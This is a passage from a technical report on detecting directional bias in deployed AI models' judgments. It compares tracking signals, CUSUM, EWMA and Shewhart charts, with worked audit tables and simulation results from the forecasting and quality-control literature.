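The factor of 2 / delta² is an approximation based on the scatter of squared errors before the shift. Squared errors are more scattered after the shift, so in practice the accuracy monitor does somewhat worse than this. The gap between the two monitors is smaller for large shifts, and by this formula they perform equally at a delta of about 1.4.

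The formula also assumes a baseline of zero. Suppose the operator has accepted an offset of +0.05, and the mean then moves to −0.05. The mean squared error is 0.0425 both before and after, so it cannot reveal the change, however many cases are checked. Squaring each error's distance from the baseline, instead of the error itself, makes the change detectable, but detection is still slow.

The formula does not hold for yes-or-no outcomes, and the Brier score can improve even as bias appears. Suppose an agent always predicts a 30% chance of success, which is correct at first and gives a Brier score of 0.21. If the success rate then falls to 20%, the predictions are 0.10 too high, but the score improves to 0.17 because the outcomes have become more predictable. Uncertainty has fallen from 0.21 to 0.16, and the bias adds back only 0.01.

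### Correlation and rank agreement

Some operators check a model by correlating its scores with human ratings, but this cannot detect a constant offset. Pearson correlation subtracts the average from each set of scores, which removes the offset. Rank correlation compares only the order of the cases, which stays the same when a constant is added to every score.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) therefore reported the offset separately from accuracy and agreement. In September 2026 they tested automated judges on several collections of human-rated work. One judge, a model called Jev, returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. It rated 258 essays by English learners on six traits, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

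Jev's rank correlation with the average of two human raters was 0.481, and the raters' correlation with each other was 0.483, so Jev seemed to rank essays about as well as a person. (The comparison slightly favors Jev, because the average of two raters is steadier than one rater.) But Jev gave exactly the human level only 13.4% of the time. Its ratings were 1.25 levels too low on average. Its mean absolute error was almost the same, 1.26, because 99.5% of its wrong ratings were too low. Raising every rating by one level increased exact agreement to 50.4%, close to the human raters' 51.4% with each other.

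The reported figures allow a rough version of Theil's calculation. About half of Jev's ratings were one level off, and most of the other errors were two levels, which gives a mean squared error of about 2.1. The squared bias is 1.25², or 1.56, so bias accounts for roughly three quarters of Jev's mean squared error.

Some agreement statistics are sensitive to offsets. Quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises disagreements by their squared size, rose from 0.15 to 0.34 when Rao and Callison-Burch moved Jev's ratings up. However, a drop in kappa alone doesn't show whether the cause is a new offset or more noise, since either could lower it.

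The offset depends on details of the reference, such as how it is rounded. When the two human raters were one level apart, Rao and Callison-Burch rounded their average up, which accounts for 0.23 levels of Jev's offset. Another judge, Perplexity's Decider, was 0.46 levels too low with halves rounded up and almost exactly unbiased with halves rounded down. If an operator changed such a rule partway through monitoring, the signed errors would show a step even though the model had not changed.

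### When signed error alone is not enough

A monitor of the mean signed error misses a model whose errors become more variable without shifting in either direction. If sigma in the running example rose from 0.20 to 0.30 and the mean stayed at zero, the share of dangerous cases going unreviewed would rise from 16% to 25%, as would the share of harmless cases sent to review. The squared error is the right statistic to monitor here, because its mean would rise from 0.04 to 0.09, a change of two standard errors after five or six audited cases.

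Rising noise also causes more false alarms in the monitor of signed error. Limits of ±0.60 are three sigmas from zero when sigma is 0.20 but only two when it is 0.30. False alarms would then occur about every 22 cases instead of every 370, and the operator might look for a bias that does not exist. A second chart, which tracks the squared distance of each error from the current mean, helps to distinguish rising noise from bias.

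The mean signed error can also be close to zero because errors in opposite directions cancel. Rao and Callison-Burch found that Gemini 3.8 Flash judged 79.6% of the yes-or-no criteria correctly on a collection of chatbot replies to health questions, with a mean signed error of only +0.2 percentage points. It wrongly passed about 10.3% and wrongly failed about 10.1%. If both rates doubled, the mean signed error would hardly change. Errors can also cancel between groups of cases, or between the two ends of a scale, as they did for Agent B.

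An operator can catch the last kind by averaging the signed errors separately for low and high judgments, or by fitting a line to references against judgments and monitoring its slope. Formal tests of calibration can also catch it, and some versions allow a check after every case. But each separate average uses fewer cases, so splitting the ten daily audits into two equal halves doubles the time needed to detect a shift of a given size in either half.

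## How do tracking signals detect directional bias?

A bias shows up in the mean signed error sooner than in accuracy, but an operator still needs a rule for deciding when that error has shifted. Inventory planners faced the same problem in the mid-twentieth century, when they had thousands of parts to forecast and nobody to check each forecast.

Many demand planners used exponential smoothing, which moves each forecast a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest demand. *Exponential smoothing* (Gardner, 2005) traces the method to Robert G. Brown, who devised a version in 1944 to track submarines for the US Navy and later applied it to the demand for naval spare parts. Smoothed forecasts lag behind when demand changes, so stocks run out or pile up until somebody notices. A tracking signal divides the accumulated or smoothed signed error by the typical absolute error, and alerts the planner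 when this ratio passes a limit. Because the ratio is relative to the typical error, the same limit can serve for cheap bolts and for engines.

In the tracking-signal literature, error is actual minus forecast. The formulas below, like the rest of this report, use judgment minus reference. This reverses the sign of every signal but doesn't change its size or limits.

### Brown's signal and Trigg's signal

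The older form, usually credited to Brown, is

Brown's signal = sum of signed errors ÷ mean absolute error

D. W. Trigg proposed the other in 1964:

Trigg's signal = smoothed signed error ÷ smoothed absolute error

Each smoothed value is α times the latest value plus 1 − α times the previous smoothed value, where α is a constant. With α at 0.1, the latest case has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9%, and the one before that 8.1%. Trigg's signal is the smoothed error divided by the smoothed absolute error. It lies between −1 and 1 because the smoothed error cannot be larger in magnitude than the smoothed absolute error. It approaches −1 or 1 only when nearly all of the weighted error is in one direction.

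The table shows both signals over one day of audits in the running example, just after the mean signed error has fallen to −0.10. The sum and the smoothed error start at zero. The smoothed absolute error, which is the denominator of both signals, starts at 0.16. This is its expected value for an unbiased model, because normally distributed errors average about 0.8 sigma in size.

| Case | Signed error | Sum | Smoothed error | Smoothed absolute error | Brown's signal | Trigg's signal |
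|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.025 | 0.169 | −1.5 | −0.15 |
| 2 | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.013 | 0.162 | −0.9 | −0.08 |
| 3 | −0.15 | −0.30 | −0.026 | 0.161 | −1.9 | −0.16 |
| 4 | −0.30 | −0.60 | −0.054 | 0.175 | −3.4 | −0.31 |
| 5 | +0.05 | −0.55 | −0.043 | 0.162 | −3.4 | −0.27 |
| 6 | −0.20 | −0.75 | −0.059 | 0.166 | −4.5 | −0.35 |
| 7 | −0.05 | −0.80 | −0.058 | 0.154 | −5.2 | −0.38 |
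| 8 | −0.40 | −1.20 | −0.092 | 0.179 | −6.7 | −0.52 |
| 9 | +0.15 | −1.05 | −0.068 | 0.176 | −6.0 | −0.39 |
| 10 | +0.05 | −1.00 | −0.056 | 0.164 | −6.1 | −0.34 |

For the first case, the smoothed error is 0.1 × (−0.25) = −0.025, and the smoothed absolute error is 0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.16 = 0.169.

The usual limit for Brown's signal is ±4. SAP's *Monitoring the Selected Forecast Model*, documentation for a widely used business system, gives 4.00 as the default, and a statistics textbook from Hawkes Learning gives the same limit. For Trigg's signal, *Monitoring and Revising Forecasts*, a set of course notes from Baylor University, gives a limit of 0.5 when α is 0.1 and 0.74 when α is 0.2. With these limits, Brown's signal raises an alarm at the sixth case. Trigg's raises one at the eighth, after an unusually large error, and falls back within its limit one case later.

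So both seem to work, and quickly. The trouble is what they do when nothing is wrong.

### What the usual limits mean for a fixed model

A limit of 4 is strict for a single error, because four times the mean absolute error is 3.2 sigma, and an unbiased model errs by that much about once in 700 cases. But Brown's numerator is a sum of errors. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of a sum of n of them is sigma times √n. Since sigma is about 1.25 times the mean absolute error, the signal has a standard deviation of about 1.25√n, so an unbiased model becomes more likely to exceed the fixed limit of 4 as n grows.

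The next table applies to a model with no bias and normally distributed errors. For simplicity, the denominator is fixed at its true value.

| Cases since the sum started | Standard deviation of the signal | Chance that it is beyond ±4 now | Chance that it has been beyond ±4 at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.8 | 15% | 18% |
| 10 | 4.0 | 31% | 46% |
| 20 | 5.6 | 48% | 77% |
| 30 | 6.9 | 56% | 90% |

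The ARL0 is about 14 cases, so at ten audits a day, nine out of ten unbiased models would trigger a false alarm within three days. After the shift in the running example, the average wait for an alarm is still about 7 cases, so an alarm is very weak evidence of bias.

Hawkes Learning adds a second rule: look for a sustained upward or downward trend in the signal. For a fixed model, this rule produces more false alarms, because a running total of pure noise drifts up and down in ways that look like trends.

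Random drift in the sum can also delay a true alarm. Suppose the sum has drifted to +0.60 by chance, just inside the limit of 0.64, when the mean error falls to −0.10. The sum then needs six cases on average to return to zero, and about six more to reach the lower limit of −0.64.

An accepted offset causes a false alarm even sooner. If the operator accepts a mean error of +0.05, the sum grows by 0.05 per case and, ignoring noise, passes the limit after about 13 cases. Subtracting this baseline from every signed error before adding it to the sum fixes the problem.

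Trigg's signal works better because old errors fade from the numerator. *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes* (Lucas and Saccucci, 1990) gives the long-run variance of a smoothed series of independent values as α / (2 − α) times the variance of one value. With α at 0.1, the smoothed error therefore has a standard deviation of 0.23 sigma. Half the mean absolute error is 0.40 sigma, so the limit of 0.5 is about 1.74 standard deviations out. (The limit of 0.74 for an α of 0.2 is 1.77 standard deviations out.) This is still a loose limit for a signal checked after every case, and it gives a false alarm roughly every 45 cases, or every four or five days of audits. That figure is approximate because it treats the denominator as constant.

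### Why self-correcting forecasts escape

Planners have kept a default threshold of 4 for decades, which they would hardly have done if it raised false alarms every other day. It doesn't in their case because their forecasts are self-correcting.

In exponential smoothing, a forecast that was too high by e comes down by α × e next time. Adding up these corrections from the start gives

sum of signed errors = (first forecast − latest forecast) ÷ α

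The forecast of a stable series stays near the series average, so the right-hand side can't grow large. With α at 0.1, the standard deviation of the sum levels off at about 2.3 times that of the noise in the series. For a fixed model, the standard deviation of the sum passes that level after five or six cases and keeps growing.

Self-correction also makes the errors from a real shift shrink over time. Suppose demand rises by D and stays there. With α = 0.1, the first forecast after the rise is too low by D on average, the next by 0.9D, and the tenth by 0.39D. The smoothed error therefore grows at first and then falls back towards zero, but the sum of the errors settles permanently at a distance of D/α from where it was. A rise of half a sigma moves the sum by five sigma.

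*Online detection of forecast model inadequacies using forecast errors* (Grundy, Killick and Svetunkov, 2025) describes the same effect in more general terms. The method needs only the forecast errors, so the forecasts can come from a statistical model, a neural network or a person's judgment. Grundy and colleagues assume that some of the original shift remains in the errors after the forecasts have adapted. In a series where each value carries over a fraction φ of the previous one, a shift in the data leaves only 1 − φ of its size in the errors after one period. If the forecasts adapted completely, there would be no shift left to detect, and in the authors' view no need to report one, since the forecasts would be good again.

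A deployed model with fixed weights does not learn from the audits, so if its mean error falls to −0.10, it stays there until somebody intervenes. Because the shift does not fade, Brown's sum can grow without limit, and Trigg's smoothed error no longer has its main weakness. In the running example, Trigg's signal settles around −0.56, which is −0.10 divided by the new mean absolute error of 0.18.

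Some deployed systems do correct themselves, though. If an operator recentres the scores every week on the latest audits, the recentring works much like exponential smoothing, and the remaining errors will understate any shift in the underlying model. In that case, the monitor should use the raw scores from before recentring.

### Resetting, windows and smoothing

The simplest way to fix Brown's signal is to restart the sum. SAP's system sets it to zero whenever the planner changes the forecasting model, which is sensible but does not help in the months between changes. An operator could instead restart it every morning and check it every evening. Over a day's ten cases the signal has a standard deviation of 4.0, so a limit at three standard deviations would be 12, not 4. Because each restart discards the previous day's evidence, the shift in the running example moves the sum by only 1.6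 standard deviations, and the check would catch it on about one day in thirteen.

A moving window keeps more of that evidence. In a sum over the latest 50 cases, the same shift amounts to 3.5 standard deviations. Once the window holds only shifted cases, which takes five days, each check has a 70% chance of finding the sum beyond the three-sigma limit. A shorter window detects large shifts quickly but misses small ones, and the operator has to choose the length before knowing how large the shift will be.

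Smoothing works like a window, except that older errors lose weight gradually instead of dropping out all at once. A smaller α gives older errors more weight, with the same trade-off as a longer window. These repairs are closely related to two better-known methods. A smoothed error with limits based on a fixed sigma is an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart, and a sum that restarts at zero whenever the evidence points the other way is a CUSUM chart.

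Forecasters often call Brown's signal "the CUSUM", although its sum has no slack and never restarts by itself. Their findings in favour of "the CUSUM" are therefore about Brown's signal.

### Simulation comparisons

The best-documented comparison is Gardner's *CUSUM vs Smoothed-Error Forecast Monitoring Schemes* (1985). Gardner simulated 1,000 series with a constant level, forecast them by exponential smoothing and added a step at period 21. He set each signal's limit to give a false alarm about every 100 periods. The table shows the average number of periods until an alarm, with α at 0.1 in both signals. Step sizes are in standard deviations of the series.

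| Step | Brown's signal, forecast α = 0.1 | Trigg's signal, forecast α = 0.1 | Brown's signal, forecast α = 0.3 | Trigg's signal, forecast α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.6 | 99.8 |
| 0.5 | 18.1 | 56.9 | 23.7 | 78.8 |
| 1.0 | 8.4 | 12.7 | 8.1 | 40.6 |
| 1.5 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 14.7 |
| 3.0 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Limit used | 6.3 | 0.47 | 4.1 | 0.36 |

Brown's signal was far better at finding small steps, and the gap grew as the forecasts adapted faster. Gardner attributes this to the fading described above, in which the smoothed error often resets before it reaches the limit. The last row also shows that a limit of 4 is about right when forecasts adapt fast. With a forecast α of 0.1, the same false-alarm rate needed a limit of 6.3.

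These results have little bearing on a fixed model. Smoothing was slow in Gardner's simulations mainly because the forecasts adapted to the shift, which shrank the errors that would have revealed it. Smoothing looks better for small shifts when the model is fixed. Lucas and Saccucci calculated run lengths for smoothed errors when the shift is permanent and sigma is known. With the same false-alarm rate of one in 100, and α chosen to suit the shift, a step of half a sigma took 17.3 cases to detect on average.

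*Automatic monitoring of forecast errors* (Gardner, 1983) had already found that the best signal depends on the forecasting method. It compared several signals, including the backward cusum, which adds up errors from the latest one backwards and tests each partial sum. For exponential smoothing, much simpler signals performed just as well. The paper recommended the smoothed error for a smoothing constant of 0.1 and the simple sum for higher values, where the smoothed error deteriorated badly. For other forecasting methods, it recommended a signal based on autocorrelation, the tendency of successive errors to resemble each other, although the backward cusum should do better when the variance of the series is constant.

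*A comparison of the relative efficiency of tracking signals in forecast control* (Krishnamurthy, 2006), a master's thesis at West Virginia University, also found that autocorrelation did well. The thesis compared five signals: Brown's sum, the smoothed error, the backward cusum, a cusum with parabolic limits, and autocorrelation. Each of 1,000 simulated demand series had 40 periods before a step and 75 after it. The steps were one, two or three sigma, or a random size in that range, and the false-alarm settings were one in 25, 50 and 100 periods. Autocorrelation had the shortest delay for most smoothing constants. When the forecast constant was 0.1, the backward cusum had the shortest delay at one false alarm in 100 periods, but autocorrelation had the shortest at one in 25 and one in 50. An operator should not make much of the ranking, because it can change with the false-alarm setting.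 The smallest step was also twice the shift in the running example.

A stronger reason not to adopt autocorrelation is that a fixed model's errors on randomly chosen cases are independent of one another both before and after a shift. If the signal measures errors from their own recent mean, it detects only the moment of change. If it measures them from zero, a shift of half a standard deviation produces an apparent correlation of 0.2, which takes about 100 cases to exceed zero by two standard errors, while the mean signed error reaches that threshold in 16.

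*The performance of tracking signals and control charts in process monitoring* (1995) compared Brown's and Trigg's signals with three control charts from manufacturing, again on errors from exponential smoothing. It examined the full distribution of run lengths as well as the average. The chart that tests each error separately had the best chance of detecting a step early, whatever the step's size. This is surprising, because such a rule took 155 audited cases to find the shift in the running example earlier. The likely explanation is that exponential smoothing adapts to the step, so the first error contains all of it and later errors contain less. A rule that misses the step at first is therefore unlikely to detect it later. A fixed model does not adapt, so every case contains the full shift and pooling cases makes it easier to detect.

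Some researchers disputed Gardner's ranking even for inventory. *Dominant tracking signals* (1988) found that published limits could give false-alarm rates substantially different from the stated ones, and that the smoothed error was substantially better than the plain sum by the paper's own new criteria. Sweet and Wilson (1989), in *Renewal-Theoretic Considerations in Evaluation of Forecast Monitoring Schemes*, noted that researchers disagreed even about how to define a run length. The dispute seems to have faded without being resolved. In 2005 Gardner left tracking signals out of a long review because the subject had "disappeared from the literature" since 1985, although both of these papers appeared after that date.

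### What carries over to model judgments

The ratio itself works well for AI judgments. Dividing by a running absolute error lets an operator use the same limits for a risk score from 0 to 1 and an essay grade from 0 to 1,000. It also keeps the signal from staying inflated when noise rises. If sigma goes from 0.20 to 0.30, the denominator climbs from 0.16 towards 0.24 over the next few dozen cases. The drawback is that bias also enlarges the denominator, though only slightly when the bias is small.

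Gardner warned that a poor initial estimate of the mean absolute error, which is the signal's denominator, changes both the detection delay and the number of false alarms. An estimate that is too low inflates the signal and causes more false alarms, while one that is too high slows detection. (Gardner's article reverses these two effects, which doesn't fit its own formula.) The error from a poor initial estimate lasts longer when α is small. For a newly deployed model, an operator should therefore estimate the mean absolute error from a batch of audited cases before switching the signal on.

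The published limits do not apply to a fixed model, and neither does the usual advice on what an alarm means. *Using false alarms to improve forecast accuracy* (1991) showed that in self-correcting forecasts even a false alarm is worth acting on. A chance run of high demand raises the forecast, which is then biased for a while even though underlying demand has not changed. A chance run of audit results in one direction does not change a fixed model, so correcting its scores after a false alarm would introduce a bias where there had been none.

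Tracking signals fail worst on yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose a model correctly gives every case a 10% chance of some harmful event. The signed error is +0.10 when the event does not happen, which is nine times in ten, and −0.90 when it does. The mean absolute error is 0.18 and sigma is 0.30, so sigma is 1.67 times the mean absolute error. The ratio for a normal distribution is 1.25, so every limit that assumes one is wrong. If Trigg's signal starts at zero with α at 0.1, ten cases in a row without an event raise it to +0.51. A perfectly calibrated model has a 35% chance of starting with such a run. The alarm would indicate that the model overestimates the risk, and an operator who believed it would lower the scores.

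For such outcomes, the operator should set the limit by simulation. This involves repeatedly drawing random outcomes from the model's stated probabilities, running the signal on each set, and choosing the limit that gives a tolerable ARL0.

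## How does a CUSUM chart detect directional bias?

Brown's sum fails on a fixed model because chance errors pile up in it indefinitely. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page, of the University of Cambridge, published the CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum") chart, which keeps the running sum but stops these errors from piling up.

### How the chart works

The operator keeps two sums, both starting at zero, and updates them after each audited case:

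1. Subtract the baseline from the signed error and divide by sigma. The result is the standardised error, z.
2. Add z − k to the upper sum, where k is a small constant, the slack. If the sum drops below zero, restart it at zero.
3. Add −z − k to the lower sum, and restart it in the same way.
4. Raise an alarm if either sum exceeds the threshold h.

As formulas, the second and third steps are

upper sum = max(0, previous upper sum + z − k)

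lower sum = max(0, previous lower sum − z − k)

The upper sum detects judgments that have become too high, and the lower sum detects those that have become too low. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides, explains why the chart needs both the slack and the restart. The slack lowers both sums by k per case on average, so they stay near zero until a bias exceeds k. Without the restart, a long period without bias would leave the sums far below zero and delay the next true alarm.

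The next table shows the chart applied to the running example with k = 0.25 and h = 8. Cases A to C come just before the mean signed error falls to −0.10, and cases 1 to 10 are the same ones used to test the tracking signals.

| Case | Signed error | z | Upper sum | Lower sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.15 | +0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | −0.10 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | +0.05 | +0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.25 | −1.25 | 0 | 1.00 |
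| 2 | +0.10 | +0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | −0.15 | −0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | −0.30 | −1.50 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 5 | +0.05 | +0.25 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 6 | −0.20 | −1.00 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 7 | −0.05 | −0.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 8 | −0.40 | −2.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 9 | +0.15 | +0.75 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| 10 | +0.05 | +0.25 | 0.50 | 2.50 |

The CUSUM chart raises no alarm on the first day. Brown's and Trigg's signals had both raised one by case 8, but their usual limits are much easier to exceed. The CUSUM chart has an ARL0 of about 370, the same as the three-sigma rule. It takes 29 cases on average to detect the shift, so the alarm typically comes on the third day. By then the model has scored about 290 cases, compared with 1,550 for the three-sigma rule.

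### Where the slack comes from

The slack follows from a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an observation is under two hypotheses. Suppose the standardised errors follow a bell curve centred on 0 before a change and on delta after it. For a single case, the logarithm of the ratio is

ln [probability density after ÷ probability density before] = z²/2 − (z − delta)²/2 = delta × (z − delta/2)

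An error above delta/2 is therefore evidence of the shift, and an error below delta/2 is evidence against it. This gives k = delta/2, or 0.25 in the running example. (For a downward shift, replace z with −z.)

Abraham Wald had already built a test from such ratios in the 1940s. His sequential probability ratio test adds up the logarithms and stops when the total crosses an upper limit, which means "shifted", or a lower limit, which means "not shifted". A monitor cannot stop at "not shifted", because the shift may come tomorrow. Page's idea was to start the test again every time it ended that way. According to *Change Detection Algorithms*, a textbook chapter, Page chose zero as the lower limit on intuition, and later proofs showed that this was the best choice. With that limit, the endlessly restarted test becomes

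total = max(0, previous total + delta × (z − delta/2))

Dividing by delta gives the upper sum of the chart.

The threshold can therefore be read as an amount of evidence. In the running example, h × delta = 8 × 0.5 = 4, so when the chart raises an alarm, the errors since the last restart are at least e⁴, or about 55, times as probable with the shift as without it. This does not mean the odds are 55 to 1 that the model is biased. The sum always equals the largest total obtainable from any starting case, so it reflects the stretch of data that looks worst, and with enough cases even an unbiased model will produce a stretch that looks bad.

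Machine-learning software often includes the CUSUM chart under the name "Page-Hinkley test". Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, point out that the two are mathematically equivalent, although the Page-Hinkley version never restarts its sum and instead subtracts the sum's lowest value so far. In practice, however, users of the Page-Hinkley test mostly take the average of all values to date as the baseline, and the literature on the test contains little about sigma. The published run lengths apply to such software only if the operator supplies a fixed baseline and standardises the errors first.

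### Is the CUSUM chart the best possible?

Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) note in *Quickest Change Detection* that Page wanted a scheme that was easy to use rather than one backed by a proof. The proofs came 17 and 32 years later.

For a given ARL0, no rule has the shortest average delay for every possible moment of change, as Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues (2025) explain in *Change, dependence, and discovery*. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, therefore judged each rule by its worst case, which *Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) describes as the longest average delay, whatever the data looked like before the change. Lorden proved that the CUSUM chart's worst case approaches the best achievable as ARL0 grows. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) calls this the first optimality result for the worst-case problem. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal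 Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, then proved that the chart is exactly optimal by this measure at every ARL0.

The worst case for a CUSUM chart is that the sum is at zero when the change occurs. Published ARL1 values usually assume that the sum starts at zero, so they already describe the worst case.

The proofs assume that cases are independent and that the operator knows the exact distribution of errors before and after the change. They also cover only a single sum used to detect a single, permanent step change. Real monitoring violates all of these conditions to some degree, with varying consequences.

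Not knowing the size of the shift does not slow detection much. A chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5 is tuned to a delta of 1, and takes 38 cases to detect a delta of 0.5. A chart tuned to 0.5 with the same ARL0 takes about 30. *Change Detection Algorithms* suggests setting delta to the smallest shift of interest, the most likely shift, or the one that would be most harmful to miss. It also describes charts that average the likelihood ratio over many possible shifts or use the best-fitting one. These have no simple updating formula, so they have to go back over past cases, but a computer can easily do this for ten audits a day.

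An error in the baseline does more harm, because it uses up slack. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) uses a CUSUM chart with slack delta/2 to monitor AI models for mobile networks. Its guarantee against false alarms still holds if the baseline moves slightly, but with the slack reduced by the same amount. In the running example, a baseline that is wrong by 0.03 reduces the slack on one side from 0.25 to 0.10 and cuts the ARL0 from 370 to about 165. An error of this size is ordinary, since an estimate from 44 audited cases has a standard error of 0.03.

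CUSUM settings chosen for one model may fail on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed a CUSUM rule on GPT-4o-mini and applied it unchanged to two other models. The rule detected drift in 6 of 18 drifting dialogues with Llama-3 70B and in 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. An operator who replaces a model should re-estimate sigma and the baseline.

Dependence between cases can be just as damaging. In an example from Bourazas, a chart has a nominal ARL0 of 200, but a correlation of 0.5 between successive errors reduces the true ARL0 to 38, and a correlation of −0.5 raises it to 743. Picking audits at random largely prevents this dependence, while auditing ten consecutive cases from one customer makes it likely. The standard remedy is to fit a time-series model to the errors and chart the part it doesn't predict. When the correlation is positive, though,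 this hides part of any lasting shift, as self-correcting forecasts do.

Finally, if sigma doubles and the mean stays put, the same chart raises an alarm after about 15 cases instead of 200. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, an online textbook chapter, passes on a remedy from the statistician Douglas Hawkins, which is to run a second CUSUM chart on

v = (√|z| − 0.822) / 0.349

This quantity has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 while sigma is unchanged, and it rises with the size of the errors in either direction. With k = 0.25 and h = 6, the chart of v has an ARL0 of 251 and detects a 50% rise in sigma after 19 cases. A shift in the mean can also set off this chart, so the operator has to read the two charts together. If the chart of v crosses its threshold only briefly while the ordinary chart crosses its own and stays there, the mean has probably moved, whereas the reverse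 pattern suggests that noise has increased.

### When the change began and how large it is

The sum is zero when recent errors show no sign of a shift, so the natural estimate of where a shift began is the first case after the last zero. In the table, the lower sum is zero after case C and stays above zero from then on. If it reaches the threshold without returning to zero, the estimated start will be case 1, which is correct.

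The estimated size of the shift, in units of sigma, is

k + (sum at the alarm ÷ number of cases since the last zero)

If the lower sum reaches 8.25 at case 26, the estimate is 0.25 + 8.25/26 = 0.57 sigma, or a mean signed error of −0.11. The formula adds back the slack that was subtracted from each error, so the result is the average of the errors since the sum was last zero.

A CUSUM chart gives only rough estimates of when a shift began and of the new mean. In a worked example from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the mean of a simulated process rises from 50 to about 56.5 at the 8th observation, and the chart raises an alarm at the 12th. The upper sum was last at zero after the 1st observation, so the estimated start of the shift is the 2nd, six observations too early. The estimated mean, 55.19, is too low because it includes those six observations.

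When an alarm comes quickly, the estimated shift is too large. The sum can reach 8 within ten cases only if the errors in those cases average more than one sigma, whatever the true mean is. Even a false alarm produces an estimated shift larger than k. The estimated date of the shift is still useful for searching the logs for a new model version or an edited prompt, but the operator should measure the size of the bias on fresh cases.

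A chart that starts at zero is slow to detect a bias that is there from the beginning. This matters most after a repair, when the operator wants to know quickly whether the repair has worked. In 1982 Lucas and Crosier proposed a head start, which sets both sums to h/2 instead of zero. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports that the head start cuts the time to detect a one-sigma shift from 10.4 cases to 6.35, while ARL0 falls only from 465 to 430. ARL0 falls so little because, with an unbiased model, the slack brings the sums back to zero in about five cases. After that the chart behaves as if it had started at zero, so the head start does not speed up detection of a bias that appears a month later.

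### EWMA charts and Shewhart charts

The EWMA chart, which S. W. Roberts introduced in 1959, plots the smoothed signed error described earlier, with these limits:

limits = baseline ± L × sigma × √[α / (2 − α) × (1 − (1 − α)²ⁿ)]

Here α is the weight of the latest case, n is the number of cases so far, and L sets the false-alarm rate. The last factor narrows the limits for the first few cases, when the smoothed error varies less. With α = 0.2 and L = 2.938, the limits settle at 0.98 sigma, which is ±0.196 in the running example.

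*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares average run lengths for these charts and for a Shewhart chart, which is the three-sigma rule:

| Delta | Shewhart, three sigmas | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | The same CUSUM with head start | EWMA, α = 0.2 | EWMA, α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 430 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 29 | 40 | 58 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 | 6.4 | 10.4 | 12.7 |
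| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

At a delta of 0.5, the CUSUM chart is four times as fast as the Shewhart chart and gives fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is faster only for shifts of around three sigmas or more, and then by less than one case. People often run the two together for this reason, according to the textbook. For an operator who audits ten cases a day, detecting a large shift less than one case sooner hardly justifies a second source of false alarms.

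Bourazas explains the weakness of the Shewhart chart by treating it as a CUSUM chart with the extreme settings h = 0 and k = 3, which raises an alarm whenever one error exceeds three sigmas. Since k should be delta/2, these settings are ideal for a shift of six sigmas. In the running example, this would be a shift of 1.2, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1.

The CUSUM chart and the EWMA chart with α = 0.2 detect bias almost equally fast. The EWMA chart is easier to explain to people who have to act on it, because its plotted value is also a running estimate of the current bias. The CUSUM chart gives a date for the change and, unlike the EWMA chart, has a restart. If chance has pushed the EWMA chart's smoothed error up to +0.10 just before the mean falls, the smoothed error has further to fall before it reaches the lower limit. The CUSUM chart's lower sum restarts at zero, so it is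 never further from its limit than it is at zero.

### Stated probabilities and yes-or-no outcomes

The charts above suit expert ratings, whose errors can roughly follow a bell curve. But if an agent gives itself a 77% chance of success, its signed error can only be +0.77 if it fails or −0.23 if it succeeds. The likelihood-ratio derivation still works for these errors because it does not require a bell curve.

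Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, worked out this version for heart surgery, where some patients are far likelier to die than others. In their data, the estimated risk of death within 30 days ran from 2.5% to 86%. The chart looks for a change in the odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. The derivation for one case goes as follows:

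1. If the stated probability p is right, the odds of the event are p / (1 − p).
2. After the change to be detected, the odds are R times as large. The probability of the event is then Rp / (1 − p + Rp).
3. If the event happens, the likelihood ratio is R / (1 − p + Rp). If it does not, the ratio is 1 / (1 − p + Rp).
4. Taking logarithms, and writing y = 1 if the event happens and y = 0 if it does not, gives

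weight = y ln R − ln(1 − p + Rp)

The chart adds this weight to the running sum and restarts at zero as before. It needs no separate slack.

For an agent that predicts its own success, the event is success, and overconfidence means that the true odds are lower than the stated ones. An operator might set R to 0.5 to look for a halving of the odds. When p = 0.77, a halving would mean a true success rate of 63%. Here 1 − p + Rp is 0.615, and its logarithm is −0.49. A failure therefore adds 0.49 to the sum, and a success subtracts 0.21. Other predictions give other weights:

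| Stated chance of success | Failure adds | Success subtracts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.05 |
| 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.59 |

A failure adds a lot to the sum if the agent was confident of success, and almost nothing if the agent expected to fail. The operator runs a second sum with R = 2 to catch underconfidence as well.

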